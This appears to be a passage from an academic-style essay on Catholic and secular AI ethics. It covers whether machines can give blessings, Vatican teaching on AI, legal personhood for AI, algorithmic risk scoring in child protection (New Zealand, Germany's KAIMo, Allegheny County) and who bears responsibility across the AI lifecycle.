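Only part of empathy can clearly be delegated to machines. A program can recognise from a message that the writer is grieving and choose a tactful reply. Whether it feels anything for the writer is a separate question, and its skill at choosing replies is weak evidence either way. The authors rely on empathy when they say that only pastors can check whether a program serves the capacity for faith. As a general claim, this is now doubtful, because a second program could probably find some gender stereotypes in a retold Bible story as reliably as a tired chaplain. A better reason to keep the chaplain is that somebody has to answer to the patient if the check fails.

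Better performance by machines weakens the premise about commitment less. After a blessing, an agent could message the patient every morning and remind the parish to visit, which would do more for the patient than many people who give blessings do. But someone else set the agent this task and can cancel it, and the agent did not bind itself. Schlögl-Flierl's 2014 essay draws a similar distinction between a person, who can keep a promise despite having changed, and an agent, which merely stays identifiable. An opponent can answer that people's loyalties also come from upbringing and circumstance. To meet this objection, the authors would need to explain what makes a commitment a person's own, and they offer little beyond freedom and the first-person perspective.

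Their premise about the body depends on the German distinction between *Körper*, a physical body, and *Leib*, a body that somebody lives in. BlessU-2 had a *Körper*, but the authors mean *Leib*, which they explain as the human union of body and mind. They say that only such beings can truly pass on God's promise, with all the experiences that have left their lives in fragments. A hospital chaplain who has been seriously ill herself, for example, speaks to a patient from experience that no amount of medical text provides. Although this doesn't prove that only the sick can comfort the sick, it explains why the patient might care who is speaking even if a program could produce the same sentence.

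The authors are less consistent about whether this could ever change. In one passage they write that machine learning systems cannot "(yet)" match bodily mediation "(completely)", which suggests that engineering might close the gap. At the end, they say without qualification that only human beings are embodied. *Digitalität und Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German church discussion paper from 2020, had taken a firmer position. It quotes the futurologist Matthias Horx, who argues that a computer with human intelligence would need flesh, pain and mortality, and would then be an organism and no longer a machine. The claim about machines then holds, but partly by definition, and it remains open whether such an organism could give a blessing.

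The term "weak AI" has a similar effect. It commonly means a system built for narrow tasks, which does not describe today's general-purpose models well. The authors connect it with the absence of will, mind and feelings, so a highly capable model could still count as weak. Calling today's systems weak in this sense does not prove that they have no will. That conclusion has to rest on a theory of mind such as the Council's, which functionalists reject.

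A footnote sets aside, as a separate question, whether strong AI, which would have a mind of its own, is desirable, and refers readers to Lob-Hüdepohl. In a footnote to the 2020 paper, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig says that society must discuss whether strong AI should exist, and considers it almost irrelevant whether it will. It is reasonable to leave this discussion out of an essay about parishes and schools. But the argument against machine blessing holds only as long as strong AI does not exist, so the answer matters to anyone who defends that argument.

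### What the Vatican adds

Lindermüller and Schlögl-Flierl wrote their essay partly because, in their view, the Church calls for an ethical use of AI in general in its documents but says less about its own use of it. One of their examples is *Antiqua et nova*, a note of 28 January 2025 on the relationship between artificial and human intelligence by two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education.

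Katholische Jugend Österreich (2026), the Austrian Catholic youth organisation, draws on the note in a position paper. On this account, human intelligence includes creativity and a share of creative power that belongs to human beings as the image of God, and reducing it to analytical ability misses much of what a human being is. This is a better starting point than a list that begins with inductive reasoning, because a theologian who starts from the image of God does not have to revise the definition of human intelligence whenever a program passes another test. However, it relies on a premise that non-believers do not share.

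Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, the most prominent form of papal teaching letter, to AI. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The date links AI to the social questions that popes have addressed since industrialisation. In an event announcement, Katholische Akademie in Bayern (2026) summarised the encyclical as saying that nobody may reduce human beings to data, efficiency or usefulness, and that technology has to serve people.

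This standard supports the two authors' scepticism about classroom analytics, which turns pupils into data in a fairly literal sense. It also raises a question about their hope that AI will save teachers time and let them pay more attention to pupils. If a school authority uses the saved hours to enlarge classes instead, the program has increased efficiency, but pupils may get less of their teacher's attention than before.

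The complaint about church documents was never quite true of Germany. The 2020 paper, with a foreword by the chair of the bishops' media commission, had already called digital culture a subject for every area of church work. The Bavarian committee's paper also covers both the Church and society. The complaint still seems fair when applied to the Vatican, since the encyclical's stated subject is protecting the human person in the age of AI. A chaplain who wants to know whether patients may use a chatbot at night will probably find local guidance more helpful.

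Schlögl-Flierl does not appear to have published a response to the encyclical. Alena Buyx, who chaired the Council when it issued its 2023 opinion, called the encyclical a "very hopeful, positive text", according to Kathpress' *Ethikerin Buyx* (July 2026).

### Legal personhood for AI

The view that final responsibility belongs to people alone also bears on whether the law should treat AI systems as persons. Companies are legal persons although they have no minds, so lacking a mind does not rule out legal personhood. A better objection is that people could use an AI system's legal personhood to avoid responsibility. For instance, a manufacturer could blame a fatal error on a program that owned nothing and could not pay compensation. That danger would remain however intelligent the program became, so the objection is not limited to today's AI.

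It could, however, conflict with the Council's concession that a machine able to act in the full sense would have to count as a person. If such a machine existed, denying it legal standing would protect human responsibility but disregard the machine's own claim to justice as a person. The two authors do not address this conflict in their footnote on strong AI.

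## Who is responsible: child protection, medicine and secular AI ethics

If machines cannot bear responsibility, some person has to answer for a decision that a machine has influenced, but which person remains an open question. Schlögl-Flierl has examined this question with Paula Ziethmann, who works at her chair and at the Center for Responsible AI Technologies. Their most detailed example is child protection, where a youth welfare office that misjudges a family may leave a child with a violent parent or take a child away from a harmless one.

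### A risk score in New Zealand

Schlögl-Flierl and Ziethmann examined a New Zealand program called the Vulnerable Children Predictive Risk Model (PRM) in *Addressing the needs and demands of child welfare* (2024). Its developers linked welfare and child protection records on 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006, about a third of all children born in the country in that period. All of them had spent time on benefits before the age of two. The developers searched 70 per cent of the sample for features of the child, family, household and community that correlated with confirmed maltreatment, kept 132 of them, and tested the resulting model on the other 30 per cent.

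The program scored the child from 1 to 10 at the start of each new period on benefits, with 10 marking the tenth of children at highest risk. A score of 9 or 10 suggested intensive intervention. Serious concerns about the program kept New Zealand from ever using it.

Philip Gillingham, a researcher at the University of Queensland whom the chapter follows closely, objects to three of the predictors. Time on benefits and single parenthood are signs of poverty, and most poor or single parents do not maltreat their children. Previous contact with child protection services counts against the parents even if the earlier report was unfounded, so a mistaken report makes a later investigation more likely.

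If five children in a group of 100 will come to harm and the program flags the 20 with scores of 9 or 10, it wrongly flags 15 families even if those 20 include all five. The philosopher Tim Dare, whose ethical analysis the chapter also uses, suggests a higher threshold for intervention. If the program flags only the ten children with a score of 10, at least five of them are wrongly flagged, and it misses any endangered child with a score of 9. Whoever sets the threshold chooses between these errors, and so makes part of the decision about every family before a caseworker opens the file.

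Dare also wants experienced professionals to judge how to respond to a score, to know that the program can misclassify families, and to keep any intervention as unintrusive as possible. Schlögl-Flierl and Ziethmann treat these as first ideas for safeguards.

### German law and the KAIMo project

When a youth welfare office has serious indications that a child's welfare is in danger, German law requires several specialists to assess the risk together. They must involve the parents and the child unless this would put the child's protection in doubt, and they must form a direct impression of the child and the home where professional judgement calls for it. Schlögl-Flierl and Ziethmann emphasise that on home visits an experienced social worker notices things she was not looking for, such as a smell in the flat.

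The state may intervene only if the parents are unable or unwilling to avert the danger. Under the standard the Federal Court of Justice set in 1956, the danger must be present and so great that considerable harm to the child is foreseeable with a fair degree of certainty. A score like New Zealand's cannot meet this standard by itself, because it ranks children against each other, and some will be in the top tenth even if none is in danger.

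German offices still have reasons to want help. They began 197,800 risk assessments in 2021 and confirmed a danger in 30 per cent of them, according to *How can AI support social work?*, an article by bidt, the Bavarian research institute for digital transformation. The institute funded KAIMo, a project whose German name means "Can an algorithm make moral calculations in a conflict?" Two universities of applied sciences and the Munich School of Philosophy ran it from 2021 to 2023.

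The project members Michael Reder, Nicholas Müller and Robert Lehmann describe the system in their introduction to Reder and Koska's *Künstliche Intelligenz und ethische Verantwortung* (2024), the volume that also contains the child welfare chapter. The system was to help youth welfare offices evaluate case files for signs of danger. The team designed three software agents that work out solutions independently, and wanted the system to document how each one reaches its solution. The professionals would still decide. This has an advantage over New Zealand's design, because a caseworker can examine documented reasoning and reject one step of it, while a single number is harder to challenge. But three agents trained on the same files could also make the same mistake, and their agreement might lead a caseworker to trust it more.

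Reder, Müller and Lehmann acknowledge that the system cannot calculate with missing values, so it has to estimate whatever is missing from a file, which can distort the result. They also cite research suggesting that in some circumstances no algorithm can be fair in every respect. A later check may correct the error, but the recommendation may already have had consequences by then.

Their case for such tools contains some tension. They mention the shortage of staff and time, but also cite the Ethics Council's condition that these systems must serve better decisions and not efficiency or savings on personnel. Schlögl-Flierl and Ziethmann likewise count speed and efficiency among AI's benefits, and add that authorities must not dismantle other social services when they introduce it. The two positions are compatible only if staff use the time saved on files for visits and conversations. None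 of these authors says who should ensure this.

### An ethics of vulnerability

The chapter is based on an ethics of vulnerability, which starts from people's exposure to harm and their dependence on others. Schlögl-Flierl and Ziethmann distinguish three sources of vulnerability. Everyone is vulnerable by being human. Some people are more vulnerable because of their situation, such as a large family in a small flat during the pandemic. Others are vulnerable because of structures, as nursing home residents were when pandemic rules isolated them. The two authors also see good in vulnerability, because it makes people open to others and to themselves.

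This changes what the word "vulnerable" refers to in the New Zealand program's name. The program looks for vulnerability in individual households. The authors object that an individualistic idea of risk makes poor families appear solely responsible for their situation and draws attention away from the institutions that contribute to it. They suggest also using AI to find out how disadvantages such as poverty and single parenthood combine, so that the welfare system can respond to these combinations.

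They also want offices to speak of "high priority" for services instead of "high risk", because they worry that stigmatised families will avoid the services they need. The new label could make parents more willing to accept help, but it will not do much for a family if "high priority" still leads to an investigation.

The authors regard everyone in the process as vulnerable: the child, the family, the social worker, the state as protector, and even the people who design the program. This is the weakest part of the account because it groups a child who may risk her life with a programmer who risks some embarrassment. The state is also an odd member of the list, since it has the power to take children from their parents. The distinction between the three sources could help rank these claims, but the authors do not use it that way. Their approach ensures that nobody's needs go unnoticed, but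 it gives less guidance than German law does when the parents' privacy conflicts with the child's protection.

### The caseworker who disagrees with the program

Including the social worker is more useful. Schlögl-Flierl and Ziethmann imagine one who decides against the program's recommendation, after which a child is harmed. If she had followed the recommendation and been wrong, she could have cited it in her defense. Because she didn't, she has to answer to her superiors and the press alone. A cautious person will foresee this. Automation bias can therefore be a sensible way to protect oneself rather than a result of trusting machines too much, and training people to be more critical would not remove the incentive.

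The Council's idea that officials should justify following a program, rather than departing from it, would help with the written record but do little to change how newspaper readers react when they learn that a computer had given a warning. The authors want social workers to use the program as a tool for reflection, alongside colleagues and supervisors. They require that social workers understand its limits, including that it lacks some of what they know about a family. They prefer the term "bias awareness" because they think nobody can promise a program free of bias.

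Their evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied four years of these decisions. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children, but with the workers' decisions the gap was 9 per cent. The workers looked at the whole situation and allowed for the algorithm's weaknesses.

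This is good evidence that people can correct a program instead of just approving its output. It does not show that they picked the right families, since the gap can shrink even if they make many errors in both groups. The study also found a problem with responsibility. Supervisors make the final decision, and the workers who had dealt with the reports felt their recommendations had little influence. Cheng and colleagues recommend regular conversations between supervisors and workers, and a function that suggests colleagues who have handled similar cases.

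When discussing the children's needs, the authors say that AI cannot take individual cases into account. This is true of a model that uses only 132 features, but less true of language models, which can read a family's entire file and pick up details that no list of features contains. According to *The problem of AI use in social work with children and families*, AI already influences how social workers communicate with families, assess their needs and plan interventions. But even a language model that reads the whole file would miss a smell in the flat that nobody wrote down. The duty to form a direct impression of the child and the home therefore remains a good reason to send a person.

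### Responsibility along the AI lifecycle

*Responsible AI, ethics, and the AI lifecycle* (Elia, Ziethmann and colleagues, 2025) deals with the people who shape an AI system's result before a caseworker or doctor sees it. Schlögl-Flierl is one of its five authors. The computer scientist Miriam Elia wrote the first draft and the others commented on it, so no particular argument can safely be attributed to Schlögl-Flierl herself.

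People influence every stage of the AI lifecycle, the processes and design decisions that take a system from an idea to real use. During planning, they decide what the system is for and whose needs it should meet. Developers then choose the data and divide them into sets for training and testing. If images of the same patient end up in both sets, the test will make the system look better than it is. Experts in the field, such as doctors, contribute knowledge that the developers lack. Auditors and regulators assess whether the system complies with the law. When a hospital introduces the system, its staff have to learn how much weight to give the output. The authors consider this more important for staff than knowing how the model works inside. After that, someone has to watch for changes in the data and decide when to retrain the system, and each update may require a new check of its safety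 and fairness.

The European Union's AI Act assigns responsibility most clearly, requiring the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks and prove its quality. Beyond this, Elia and colleagues do not say who must answer for an error at each stage. They suggest having a person coordinate a project's ethical knowledge, but that role does not in itself give the person authority to stop a release.

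Their main aim is a shared attitude among everyone involved, supported by four concepts. Generalizability means that a system works on new cases, and adaptability means that it keeps up with a changing world. Translationality means moving a system from research into an existing workplace. Transversality comes from the philosopher Wolfgang Welsch, who thinks that modern societies contain many forms of rationality and that reason consists in finding transitions between them. Applied to bias, this means that a team has to be able to move between different views of it. To a statistician, bias is a deviation that may be harmless or even useful, but to a patient whom the system serves badly because the data included few people like her, it is an injustice. The concept provides a good reason why neither technicians nor ethicists should settle the matter alone, but not a way to decide whose view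 prevails if they still disagree when the system is due for release.

To put the attitude into practice, the paper proposes DARE, a set of cards and guiding questions. Developers would use it when they set a product's goals, choose their methods, and look back before the next round of work. In a University of Augsburg press release (2025), Elia says that ethics must be as easy as possible to integrate because everyone is short of time. This is realistic about software companies, but some ethical questions ought to take time, especially those that might delay a product. It is still unknown whether the cards change what developers build, and the paper proposes comparing trained teams with a control group to find out.

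According to the University of Augsburg, Schlögl-Flierl takes part in a pilot project on AI in diagnostic imaging at the Center for Responsible AI Technologies. This is apparently "Medaicine", which a 2023 conference paper described as a study of the social and ethical aspects of AI in medical imaging. The centre's researchers use an approach called embedded ethics, in which ethicists work with developers while a system is being built instead of judging the finished product. No findings from the pilot seem to have been published, so there is no evidence from it yet on whether this approach improves diagnoses or makes responsibility clearer.

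In a hypothetical case, a radiologist misses a tumour after a program marks the scan as clear. The developers had trained the program on images from a different type of scanner, and the hospital had bought it without testing it locally. The radiologist is responsible for her reading, the hospital for not testing the program, and the provider for not stating where it is reliable, and one party's responsibility does not remove another's. The patient also needs one person who will explain what happened, but the lifecycle paper does not provide for such a person.

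*Verantwortung im Feld der Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI)* (Ziethmann and Schlögl-Flierl 2024) also deals with responsibility in AI research. Its subtitle describes this as a big topic put into practice on a small scale.

### The responsibility gap

Everyone involved in the case of the missed tumour had done something wrong, but secular philosophers have worried more about cases in which nobody has. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described what he called a responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible for what they can foresee and control, but a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do something that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Neither then seems to be to blame, and the machine cannot be blamed either.

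The Council's principle that final responsibility belongs to people does not close this gap. It rules out holding the machine responsible, but Matthias's argument already does so. The lifecycle approach does better because it covers what people did before the error. The maker may have been unable to predict a particular error, but could know that a learning system changes and needs watching. If nobody watched it, someone neglected a duty and can be held responsible for that. This removes much of the apparent gap, leaving the cases in which everybody took reasonable care and the system still did harm.

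In *Responsible AI*, Ana Paula Gonzalez Torres of Aalto University also argues that legal liability alone cannot put ethical principles into effect along the whole chain of people who develop and supply AI. She therefore treats responsibility as a virtue, as Hagendorff does, and suggests aids such as "flagging words" that alert people to the ethical questions of their stage and role. These aids are very similar to the cards that Elia and colleagues recommend. She bases her proposal on ideas about responsible innovation and virtue, not on theology.

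### Whether theology adds anything

A secular ethicist could accept nearly every premise in these papers. The child welfare chapter relies on German law, children's rights, research on social work and an empirical study from Pennsylvania. The lifecycle paper relies on European regulation, technical standards and Welsch's philosophy, and contains no theology. Schlögl-Flierl and Ziethmann call the ethics of vulnerability "more theological, but not exclusive", but every requirement in their chapter would still hold without the word "theological". Theology could have played a larger part, as it does in another chapter of the same volume, where Nicole Kunkel appeals to the image of God to oppose the idea of humane autonomous weapons.

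One could reply that the theology is left out intentionally, since a youth welfare office could hardly act on an argument from Genesis. But this implies that readers do not need the theology.

A better reply starts from the harm that remains when nobody is at fault. Matthias ties responsibility to control, but an ethics of vulnerability can tie it to need. On this view, an institution owes an explanation and help to anyone who depends on it and comes to harm through it, whether or not anyone made a mistake. This answers the remaining gap, although Schlögl-Flierl and Ziethmann do not develop it and it is not specifically theological. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 1985 that our special responsibilities arise from other people's vulnerability to what we do, and strict liability already makes some manufacturers pay for damage without proof of fault.

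Theology can make its most distinctive contribution by helping the caseworker who is afraid of being wrong. If she believes, as Flierl and Schlögl-Flierl do, that people keep their dignity even when they fail, she has less reason to hide behind a program's recommendation and can more easily admit that she misjudged a family. The child welfare chapter does not make this connection, though it describes how much social workers want to safeguard their decisions, and the point would fit well there.

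Secular institutions can pursue the same end by other means. Airlines and aviation authorities run reporting systems that protect pilots who disclose honest mistakes, and a youth welfare office could do the same. Such a system would help believing and unbelieving caseworkers equally, and it would probably change more decisions than a doctrine that only some of them hold. It would not relieve a caseworker's guilt after a child has died, when the belief that failure does not cancel a person's worth may matter a great deal to those who share it.
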